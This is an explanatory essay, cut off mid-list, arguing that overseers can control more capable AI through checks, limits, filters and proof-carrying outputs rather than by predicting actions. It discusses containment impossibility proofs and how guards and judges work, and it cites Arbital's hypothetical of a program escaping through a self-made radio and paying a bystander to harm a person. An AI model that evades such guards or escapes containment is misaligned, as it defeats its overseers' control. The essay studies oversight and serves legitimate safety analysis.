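# Oversight methods that work without predicting what the overseen system will do

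## What predicting and checking a system mean

Overseeing a system means deciding whether to accept what it produces, block what it is about to do, or stop it. The *overseer* is the person, institution or weaker program that makes this decision, and the *overseen system* is whatever the decision concerns. People in AI safety worry about the case where the overseen system is more capable than its overseer at the task. A common argument is that oversight must then fail, because controlling an agent requires knowing what it will do, and nobody can know what a smarter agent will do. But "knowing what it will do" can mean several things, and people usually separate these meanings with an example from chess.

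### Deep Blue and its builders

Deep Blue was a chess computer that could evaluate 200 million positions a second. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the machine lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

If one of Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted every move it would make, that programmer could have played chess at least as well as Deep Blue by playing the predicted moves. None of the programmers played that well, so none of them could predict all its moves. They gave up any hope of doing so when they set out to build a program that played better than they did.

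Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind greater than the human one. His editor rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later presented a formal version of the principle as an impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

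Vinge's principle is about what an observer can work out in the time available and without a machine's help. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but a person working through one position a second, without sleep, would need more than six years to reproduce a single second of the machine's search. The principle also doesn't apply where the observer already plays perfectly, as most adults do at tic-tac-toe.

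The programmers did, however, know some things about how Deep Blue would play. They had written the procedure that searched possible continuations and scored them, so they knew it would pick moves leading towards won positions. They could expect it to beat them and nearly everyone else, but they were less sure about Kasparov. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a drawn match was the most likely result, and still expected a draw going into the last game.

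### The random player

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to argue that a forecast of the result is not just many forecasts of moves added together.

Suppose someone plays chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal option. If there are twenty legal moves, the player can give each one 5% and be perfectly calibrated, meaning that things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. A better player will give higher probabilities to moves that look sensible. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the player wrote down for Deep Blue in that position. On every turn, the player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

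The difference is clearest when an opponent plays a move the human thought very unlikely. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if it estimates a higher chance of winning after *z* than after any other move, including the move *x* that the human thought best. So a surprising *z* is probably stronger than it looks, and the human should become more pessimistic. When RandomBlue plays the same *z*, it has randomly picked a move that the human had good reason to think poor, and the human can become more optimistic. Kasparov reacted pessimistically in 1997 when Deep Blue declined a short-term advantage. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him as writing afterwards that it had shown "a very human sense of danger".

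Although the moves settle the result, the human can hold identical beliefs about both opponents' moves and opposite beliefs about the result, only because the human cannot calculate one from the other. Someone with unlimited computing power could multiply the probabilities out along every possible game and would get the same chance of winning against both opponents. No real player can do this, so the belief about the result has to come from knowing how the opponent selects its moves. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, in which the observer grows less confident about a system's exact actions and more confident about where they will lead.

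### Predicting a result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gives an everyday example outside chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that the car will arrive at the airport. Yudkowsky writes that to make this prediction, the visitor has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

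One reader of the essay pointed out that even a system without intelligence can have outcomes that are easier to predict than its actions. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature well, but we can hardly predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

All of this depends on knowing the goal. In *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, argues that if Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and more, he cannot work out what she will do. He can narrow his expectations further only by considering what would be good or bad for her aims. A passenger who is unsure whether his skilled driver wants him to catch his flight therefore cannot predict where the car will stop. Without knowing the goal, an observer can still predict something, but much less. In Arbital's example,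 an engineer looking at an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that they carry electricity efficiently without any idea what the electricity is for.

### Bounding every result

A player can also be confident of not losing a game without knowing the opponent's moves or aims. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues finished a proof that checkers, played perfectly, is a draw. They produced an explicit strategy that never loses, without analysing each of the game's roughly 500 billion billion positions. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2007) quotes them as saying that a program using this strategy achieves "at least a draw against any opponent".

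In some chess positions, a human can draw against a much stronger program without predicting its moves. Stockfish, a current chess program, has a rating of about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest any human has reached. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which Stockfish has extra pieces and scores itself as clearly winning, although the pieces can accomplish nothing. The human draws by moving the king back and forth and declining every piece Stockfish offers. The position is unusual, and the same human would lose from the normal starting position.

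The difference is easy to write down. Let *a* stand for an action of the system, *d* for the defence or safeguard that the overseer adopts, and *v(d, a)* for how well things turn out for the overseer. Predicting an action means putting a probability on each *a*. Predicting a result means estimating *v* from what one knows of the system's aims and skill. Bounding means finding the worst value that any *a* could produce, and choosing the *d* for which this worst value is highest:

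max over *d* of ( min over *a* of *v(d, a)* )

That expression includes neither the probability of any action nor any goal of the system. Its guarantees are pessimistic, though. Schaeffer's strategy, for example, guarantees only a draw, even against a beginner.

### From "what will it do?" to "is this acceptable?"

A cashier can check whether a banknote is acceptable without predicting what the customer will try or working out who might have forged it, or how. The cashier tilts the note, looks for the watermark, and takes it or hands it back. This takes a few seconds, though a forgery may have taken months to make. A shop can also decide what is acceptable before anyone walks in. If it never keeps more than £200 in the till, no thief can take more than £200 from it, whatever the plan.

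Instead of predicting the system's action, an overseer can wait for the action and check it, or arrange matters beforehand so that every possible action is tolerable. In both cases, the overseer reasons about "any action that passes" or "any action it could take", not about a particular action that somebody foresaw. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* states this as a rule for agents that design other agents. They should refer to their successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers", that is, only in statements beginning "for every action" or "there is an action".

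Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took formal proof as the best available model of reasoning about a successor, because a proof can cover all of the successor's actions without listing them. However, they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. More recently, Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, also uses proof, for programs that are very hard to analyse in advance because they modify themselves while running. She proposes that each modification must come with a proof, which makes it possible to prove things about the whole system without knowing which modifications it will make.

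### Terms

A *specification* is an exact statement of what counts as a correct answer or a permitted action. For banknotes, it is the central bank's list of features, such as a particular watermark, a particular thread and ink that changes colour. For a program that sorts a list, the specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order.

A *worst-case guarantee* holds for everything the system could do, however unlikely. The £200 limit on the till is an example because it applies whatever the staff do. Even a long record of no staff theft doesn't give such a guarantee, since someone could still steal in the future.

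The remaining two terms describe how good a check is, and an inspection of goods illustrates both. A supplier delivers 1,000 sealed boxes and says that they are all full. The inspector chooses 44 of them at random, opens those, and accepts the delivery if none is empty. *Completeness* means that a true claim, honestly argued, gets accepted, and this check has it: if every box is full, the delivery passes. *Soundness* means that a false claim gets rejected, except with a small stated probability. Suppose that at least 100 of the boxes are empty. The chance that all 44 opened boxes turn out to be full is then at most 0.9 to the power of 44, which is just under 1%. It makes no difference which boxes the supplier left empty, or why. (The check says much less about a delivery with only three empty boxes, so the claim it tests is really "fewer than 100 are empty".)

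Soundness requires more than a good track record. A lamp that exposed 99 of the last 100 forged notes does not have a 1% soundness error, because a forger who studies the lamp can make only copies of the note that got through. The inspector's error stays at 1% even if the supplier knows the method, because the supplier cannot know which boxes the inspector will draw at random.

### What may still need forecasting

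The inspector still has to forecast some things. The 1% figure assumes that the supplier cannot foresee the draw or refill boxes afterwards. Assumptions like these are *remaining predictions*, things that must still be forecast for a mechanism to work even when the system's individual choices don't have to be. A method of oversight may have to forecast five things, including those choices.

The system's *choices* are its individual moves, answers or turns at a junction. Vinge's principle concerns these choices, and a method that depends on predicting them becomes unreliable as soon as the system is more capable than its overseer.

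A system's *abilities* are what it could do if it tried. The passenger relied on the driver's skill, and a central bank that chooses a watermark relies on forgers being unable to copy it. Campbell misjudged the result of the 1997 match even though he had helped build Deep Blue. Abilities are hardest to forecast when they depend on facts the overseer doesn't know.

There is also the *environment*, meaning how the world responds to what the system does. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a competent human. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only if the player has no moves outside the game. In its example, a program turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face.

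The *checker's errors* matter because someone or something has to apply the specification. In an example from Arbital, a person of the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house. A good solution would have failed the check, which is a failure of completeness. Checkers can also make the opposite error and accept bad work. Even the checkers proof had to be read and judged by people. Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist who had seen the details, put his confidence in it at only "close to 100 percent" in Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. Sometimes the way results depend on the checker's errors can be stated exactly. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* studies small neural networks that check their own reasoning steps, and proves that the checking is sure to improve results if its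 errors stay within suitable bounds.

The last thing to predict is *what training produces*. Deep Blue's builders could say what it was aiming at because they had written its rule for choosing moves; by Campbell's account, the machine learning of the time was too primitive to help them much. Developers of modern AI systems instead write a training procedure, which produces a network whose rule for choosing nobody wrote and people can read only in part. For such a system, "it will try to win" is a prediction about the effect of training, and so is "it will judge fairly" if the overseer is also a trained network.

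## The arguments that control requires prediction

People who think an overseer must predict a system's choices usually rely on one of four arguments. The first, from Yampolskiy, is a proof by contradiction about minds smarter than ours. Two more come from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. The fourth comes from computer science and is based on a question that no program can answer correctly in every case.

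### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

Yampolskiy's proof extends the argument about Deep Blue's programmers to any superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions would be as smart as it is. The definition rules this out, so nobody can predict the decisions.

The contradiction depends on assuming that someone can predict *all* the system's decisions. Giving up that assumption means accepting only that some decisions are unpredictable, not that all of them are. The proof doesn't rule out someone who foresees nine decisions in ten, because that person would still decide worse than the system. Yampolskiy grants that forecasts better than chance remain possible. He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable in outline even though nobody can work out their details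 without running them.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI permanently impossible, though people can still aim for safer AI. This conclusion also assumes that nobody can guarantee safety without predicting particular actions. He does not argue for that assumption, and Schaeffer's checkers strategy is a counterexample, at least within a game, because it never loses and does not predict any opponent's moves. He even quotes a passage from Arbital in which Vinge's principle has nearly the opposite implication, that a designer has to approve another agent's design "without knowing the other agent's exact future actions".

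Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more directly that AI cannot be controlled. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, even on a highway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over at the first safe spot, and under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good. He argues that no arrangement offers both control and safety, because people who keep control can give dangerous or malicious orders, and people who hand it over are no longer in control.

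This dilemma has little to do with prediction, because a passenger who foresaw that the car would stop on the highway would be in just as much danger. The dilemma also treats control as giving orders. A device that holds the car below 30 km/h works the same way under all four arrangements, whoever decides where the car goes. Yampolskiy would probably reply that a speed limiter is not enough, because he holds that where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". He may be right about how much safety people need, but that is no reason to think the limiter will fail to keep the car below 30 km/h.

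In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction comes before alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose values match our own. They say safety always means keeping outcomes inside some target set, such as those where humanity survives, or only those where a system does not lie to its operators. To build a system that stays inside that set, they argue, people must first be able to predict whether its actions will lead there.

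They agree that nobody has to predict every output, but they reject the usual reply that knowing a system's goals is enough. If "goal" is only shorthand for what the system tends to bring about, anyone who knows the goal has already predicted the behaviour. If the system acquired its goal in training, nobody can be sure what that goal is. They imagine a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze and starts painting the whole floor red once it has access to red paint. Knowing the goal would be enough if engineers had written it in directly, but the systems most likely to become generally intelligent do not have goals of that kind.

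The argument that control requires prediction is a good one against overseers who rely on a system's goals, because they have to forecast what training produced. It is much weaker against overseers who rely on limits, like a shop that never keeps more than £200 in its till. The shop can predict that a thief will take at most £200 from the till. That is a prediction about an outcome, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require, but the shop can make it without knowing anything about the thief.

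Their essay also contains a more ambitious argument, which they call the self-prediction argument:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty. It has to weigh the reasons to find out where they lead.
2. If there were a method for predicting whether a very intelligent system is safe, the system could apply the method to itself, and would then know those results in advance.
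3. So there can be no such method.

They support the second step with two claims. The first is that a safety test has to be simpler than the system it tests, since otherwise the test might need overseeing too. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent system can run anything much simpler than itself. They don't prove the first step and claim only that it is plausible. They also concede that the argument rules out only certainty, because people regularly predict their own decisions with high confidence.

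One of their examples is a person deciding between pasta and ratatouille for dinner. Suppose the kitchen contains only the ingredients for those two dishes. Before thinking it over, the cook cannot be certain which dish it will be, but can be quite certain that it won't be oysters. A proof that a system stays within its limits would give the system the same sort of knowledge about itself, because the proof would hold for every result the deliberation could have without revealing which one it will be. The second step therefore fails for a system that lacks the means to leave the target set. If a system has the means, and only its own weighing of reasons keeps it inside the set, the argument is as strong as its first step.

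Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a theorem from 1970 to argue that merely probable forecasts are not enough for control. They take the theorem to mean that any controller must have the same structure as the AI it controls. Such a controller would be about as complex as the AI and might need just as much oversight.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that anyone who builds a controller has to build a model, whether they mean to or not. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The wind, the light and the bird's angle of flight are disturbances. The bird and the gun make up the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and together they determine whether the shot hits.

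In the mathematics, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator makes a response *r*, and the pair fixes an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy:

H(Z) = − Σ *p(z)* log₂ *p(z)*

Here *p(z)* is how often outcome *z* occurs. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and one bit when two outcomes are equally common.

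A room with a heater and a cooler shows how the proof works. The weather is the state of the system, and each cell gives the resulting temperature. In the last column the heater runs at full power until a cut-out stops it at 45°C.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool | Full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 10°C | 0°C | 45°C |
| Mild | 30°C | 20°C | 10°C | 45°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C | 45°C |

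Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common. If a regulator does nothing, the temperature is 10, 20 or 30 degrees equally often, which is an entropy of 1.58 bits. If it heats on cold days, cools on hot days and does nothing on mild days, the temperature is always 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

Now suppose that on mild days the regulator tosses a coin between doing nothing and heating. The room is at 20 degrees five days in six and at 30 degrees on the sixth, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits. The regulator could do better by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome, here 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby prove that, in general, a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It might still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but this is needless complication, since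 using only one of them leaves the entropy unchanged. The simplified regulator assigns one response to each state. This rule is a mapping *h* from the set of states *S* to the set of responses *R*, and Conant and Ashby call the mapping a model.

For the room, the "model" is a list with three entries: heat when cold, do nothing when mild, cool when hot. To write the list, a designer needs to know the table and, in harder cases, how often each kind of weather occurs. But the regulator responds to weather that has already arrived, so it does not have to forecast tomorrow's.

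Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, says that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. Their proof gives the regulator the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. Even after he repairs this, the theorem shows only that the best simple regulator behaves like one that first works out the state and then responds, though it may not do this internally. The mathematician John Baez, quoted by a reader under Wentworth's post, got stuck on the original paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state the theorem's assumptions or conclusion.

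The table's last column illustrates another complaint, that Conant and Ashby's measure doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A regulator that runs the heater at full power every day ignores the weather, but the room is always at 45 degrees, so its entropy is also zero and it counts as being as good as the sensible regulator. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a regulator that keeps the outcome constant by letting the streets fill with garbage. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular.

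According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, cognitive scientists have still cited the theorem, along with a related principle from control theory, as mathematical support for the importance of internal models.

Wentworth also proves a theorem that uses a stronger sense of "model". His regulator receives information in two parts and must choose what to keep from the first before it sees the second. It is like a driver who studies a city map, hands it back, and only then learns her destination. She must remember everything on the map that could matter for any route, whereas a list of turns would be enough if she had known the destination in advance. Wentworth shows that if the later tasks are varied enough, and the regulator keeps no more than it needs, what it keeps is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the states of the system. This theorem does not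 require a cashier who checks banknotes to have a model of the customers, because the cashier's task is the same with each of them.

We can apply the original theorem to oversight by letting the "states" be an AI system's possible outputs and the "responses" be *accept* and *block*. The best simple overseer is then a rule that assigns one of those responses to each output, so the theorem describes an overseer who checks outputs. Because the rule has only two responses and can assign the same one to a million different outputs, it can be far simpler than the AI. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the controller must match the AI in structure, which is Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry.

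A subtler form of the worry is that an overseer who doesn't predict will always act too late. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause, using a cow as the example. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after some cooling has happened. If icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and the cow starts producing more heat before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call the response to errors "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it always lets some variation through. An overseer who waits for damage is responding to errors in this way. An overseer who inspects an output before releasing it acts after the system has made its choice but before the choice has had any effect, and so can prevent the damage without having foreseen the choice.

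*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators that observe only part of the system, and also notes that the result concerns behaviour, not inner structure. A reader objected that a room thermostat keeps the temperature steady without modelling anything. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) deals with such cases by changing what counts as having a model.

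Virgo and colleagues start with an agent, its environment, and a set of good situations. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of good situations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then attribute to each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the conditions paired with that state in the collection. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it this way, with beliefs that change consistently as the agent receives new input and that always imply its goal is met.

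The theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the environment is in one of the good conditions and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. For this reason they do not conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that a designer must begin by building a model. A locked door or a speed limiter is a regulator like the doorstop. Its designer had to know something about doors or engines, but the device itself does not track what anyone plans to do.

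Some machine learning results show that capable agents contain substantial models. Virgo and colleagues mention Richens and colleagues (2025), who extract world models from agents trained on several tasks. An earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, which a commenter brings up under Wentworth's post, proves that an agent able to adapt when its circumstances change must have learned a causal model of its environment. These results suggest that a capable AI system will have a model of its surroundings, possibly including the people who oversee it. They don't show that those people must have a model of the system, particularly if their only task is to accept or block what it produces.

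### Requisite variety

Ashby had earlier worked out how many responses a regulator needs. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), seems to rule out effective oversight of a more capable system, because that system can do more things than the overseer has responses for.

The law assumes that if a regulator responds to two different disturbances in the same way, the outcomes differ. A regulator with two responses to eight disturbances must use at least one response for four or more of them, so there will be at least four different outcomes. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, at least *D*/*R* outcomes remain. In bits, three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves two bits of outcome. To get a single outcome from eight disturbances, the regulator needs eight responses. By the same reasoning, an overseer who faces a million possible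 tricks needs a million countermeasures and has to know which one fits.

The argument is simple arithmetic, so only its assumption is open to question. The first three columns of the heating table satisfy the assumption, because each response gives a different temperature in each kind of weather. The last column does not, because full power gives 45 degrees whatever the weather. Blocking is the same kind of response. If a mail server deletes an attachment unopened, the result is the same whichever virus it contained, so one response is enough for all of them.

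An overseer can also reduce the number of disturbances before having to respond to any. Suppose a program could leak a confidential file in eight ways, six of which need a network connection. Unplugging the network cable removes those six. By Ashby's count, two suitable responses to the remaining two disturbances may leave only one outcome. Ashby's example of this kind of defence was a tortoise's shell, which protects the animal from both bites and blows. He contrasted it with defence by skilled counter-action.

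Unplugging the cable also makes the system less useful, because the cable carried traffic that people wanted. The count of eight ways to leak the file is itself a prediction. If the program can turn its own circuits into a radio, as in Arbital's example, there is a ninth way, which unplugging the cable doesn't block. The overseer therefore has to predict which routes out the environment offers, but not which one the program would choose.

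### The halting problem

The most technical of the arguments comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or go on for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmfulness would answer it:

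1. Suppose there is a procedure, *Harm*, that always finishes and correctly reports whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* only calculates and affects nothing outside the computer.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, carries out an action that harms people.
4. *HaltHarm* does harm exactly if *T* stops. So by applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm*, anyone could find out whether *T* stops.
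5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such procedure as *Harm*.

For instance, *T* might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop if it finds one. Whether *HaltHarm* is dangerous then depends on whether the conjecture is true.

Alfonseca and colleagues further assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including *HaltHarm*, and conclude that no procedure can solve the problem of containing the machine. They also point to a more general result, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. No procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

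The proof is correct, but it uses an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting on the world "when there is a reason to predict" that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Prediction is part of this definition, and their control procedure first calls *Harm* and then either disables the program or lets it run. The overseer must judge each program before it starts, and must never pass a harmful program or stop a harmless one. If the overseer were allowed to stop harmless programs, the problem would be easy, because disabling every program would keep all the harmful ones from running. Such an overseer would be useless, but it shows that the proof rules out sorting every program perfectly, not preventing harm.

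*HaltHarm* itself is easy to make safe. A guard between the program and the outside world can block the harmful action when the program attempts it. The guard has to recognise the action as harmful, but it works whether or not *T* ever finishes. A theorem by the computer scientist Fred Schneider describes which rules a monitor can enforce by stopping a program in this way.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can test an arbitrary AI system for alignment, and build a filter that does not need such a test. The system takes an input *i* and produces an output *o*. A second program, the judge *J(i, o)*, returns "true" if the output is acceptable for that input, and the filter then releases *o*. Otherwise the filter releases a substitute that the judge is sure to accept, such as a polite refusal. The filter therefore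 gives a worst-case guarantee that the judge accepts every released output, whatever the system is like or aims at.

Testing the same system on every possible input in advance would be infeasible. There are 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits, and at 300 bits this is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The filter only has to examine the outputs that the system actually produces. But the judge has to run every time, and each substitute makes the system a little less useful.

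The filter also works only if the system finishes, because otherwise the judge has nothing to examine. A simple feed-forward neural network, which passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, always finishes. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which it might never do, so developers cap the number of steps.

Agents are harder to judge than single outputs because an agent is typically a model running in a loop, in which each action changes the model's next input. Melo and colleagues point out that a judge defined for single outputs gives no guarantee about the loop as a whole. For example, a bank that approves any transfer under £100 can lose nearly £100,000 in a thousand transfers. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps, so that the judge can assess a complete run, but that assessment comes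 after the money has been transferred. To prevent the loss, the judge would have to check the record of earlier transfers before approving each new one.

Melo and colleagues regard the judge as the main practical difficulty. Whether a judge has to predict anything depends on what it checks. It can check whether a number lies between 0 and 1 without predicting anything, but to decide whether an email will cause harm, it has to forecast what the recipient will do with it. Even then, it doesn't need to forecast which email the system would write.

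### Accepting only what comes with a proof

An overseer can also decide whether to accept a program before it runs, as long as it does not have to classify every program as harmful or harmless. Suppose the overseer accepts a program only if it comes with a formal proof that it is harmless. Checking the steps of a formal proof is mechanical and always finishes. *HaltHarm*, with its unproved conjecture, would come without a proof, so the overseer would reject it without finding out whether it was dangerous. Turing's theorem does not rule out this method, because the overseer does not try to classify the programs it rejects.

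Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They say that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They do not consider that the errors can all be of one kind. If the definition of harm is right and the proofs are valid, an overseer who approves only programs proven harmless makes mistakes only by rejecting harmless programs.

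*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, uses an analogy to show that some programs are predictable even though no procedure can predict what every program will do. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

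An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used has since become evidence for this reply. A "busy beaver" is a machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among very simple machines with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. When they wrote, the busy beaver was unknown even for five states, and the best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that this candidate is a busy beaver.

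Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being contained or being moral are decidable. One limit of the theorem is that it covers what a program computes but not how long the program takes. For example, anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

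Alfonseca and colleagues had expected the reply about particular programs. They write that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence would have to be general enough to help with epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that engineers could in principle design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary.

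Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure. They agree that the argument proves too much as it stands, because it would also show that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary program works as a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. But they think it leaves engineers with a burden of proof. Language models that can store and retrieve data can already simulate any computation, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum know of no promising way to build a highly intelligent system without that ability.

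This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a whole AI system is harmless. It matters much less for filters and guards, which work even on a fully general machine if its running time is limited and all its actions have to pass through them.

### What is left of the arguments

Yampolskiy's proof does rule out one kind of oversight, in which the overseer compares each decision with the one they expected and intervenes when the two differ. With a more capable system, such an overseer would often intervene against the best decisions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument holds wherever safety depends on a system's goals, because someone then has to predict the result of training.

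In practice, Conant and Ashby's theorem means that if different actions call for different responses, the overseer has to find out what the system is doing in time to respond. Under Ashby's law, an overseer who tries to counter each action individually will run out of responses, which is a reason to block whole classes of action or remove the means of carrying them out.

Alfonseca and colleagues' result implies that no overseer can sort all programs into harmful and harmless without mistakes. An overseer that never approves a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones. The number it rejects depends largely on whether the system can supply evidence that its work is acceptable, and whether the overseer can check that evidence with far less effort than doing the work would take.

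## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but his audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes. They didn't have to know how he had found the factors or whether he was honest, and the result would have been just as certain if a machine had printed it.

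An overseer who gets evidence like Cole's can accept work from a far more capable system. Many tasks don't come with such evidence, but computer scientists can precisely describe the ones that do.

### Answers with a short certificate

They use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check. A problem belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure *V* that reads a question *x* together with a proposed piece of evidence *w*, called a certificate, and meets three conditions:

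- If the answer to *x* is yes, *V* accepts at least one certificate.
- If the answer is no, *V* rejects every certificate.
- The length of the certificate and the running time of *V* grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*.

The first condition is completeness and the second is soundness, here without any chance of error.

Suppose a school has 60 exams and 10 time slots, and wants to know whether it can schedule them so that no student has two exams at once. There are 10⁶⁰ ways to put the exams into the slots. But a secretary can check a proposed timetable, which is the certificate here, by going through the students one at a time.

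The class P contains the problems that a procedure can answer in a similarly limited time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe P differs from NP. If they are right, no method can quickly find a timetable for every school as the number of exams grows.

The conjecture that P does not equal NP is of little use to an overseer, although people often cite it as a reason to expect that checking is easier than doing. The definition of NP guarantees a fast check whether or not the conjecture is true. If P equaled NP, and the method for solving these problems were fast enough to use, the overseer could produce the timetables too. The conjecture also concerns only the hardest cases, so a school can't use it to tell whether its own timetable is hard to find. It doesn't help with tasks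 outside NP either, where even a correct answer may have no certificate that anyone can check quickly.

Encryption, unlike checking an answer, depends on some problems being hard. The widely used RSA system protects messages only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers, so its users have to forecast what attackers will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported in December that the US government and eight large companies were urging a rapid move to newer forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. A fast way to factor would expose old RSA messages, but people could still check Cole's multiplication as before.

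### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A proof that the school has no workable timetable has to rule out all 10⁶⁰ arrangements, but it can sometimes be short. For example, if every two of eleven of the exams share a student, ten slots are not enough, and the secretary can confirm this by looking up 55 pairs. But some schools have no workable timetable and no such group of eleven exams.

Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form a class called coNP. Most computer scientists also believe that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, some problems in NP, including this one, have "no" answers that no short certificate can prove.

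Much of what an overseer wants to know has the same form. Compare two claims about a program:

- There is an input on which the program misbehaves.
- On every input, the program behaves correctly.

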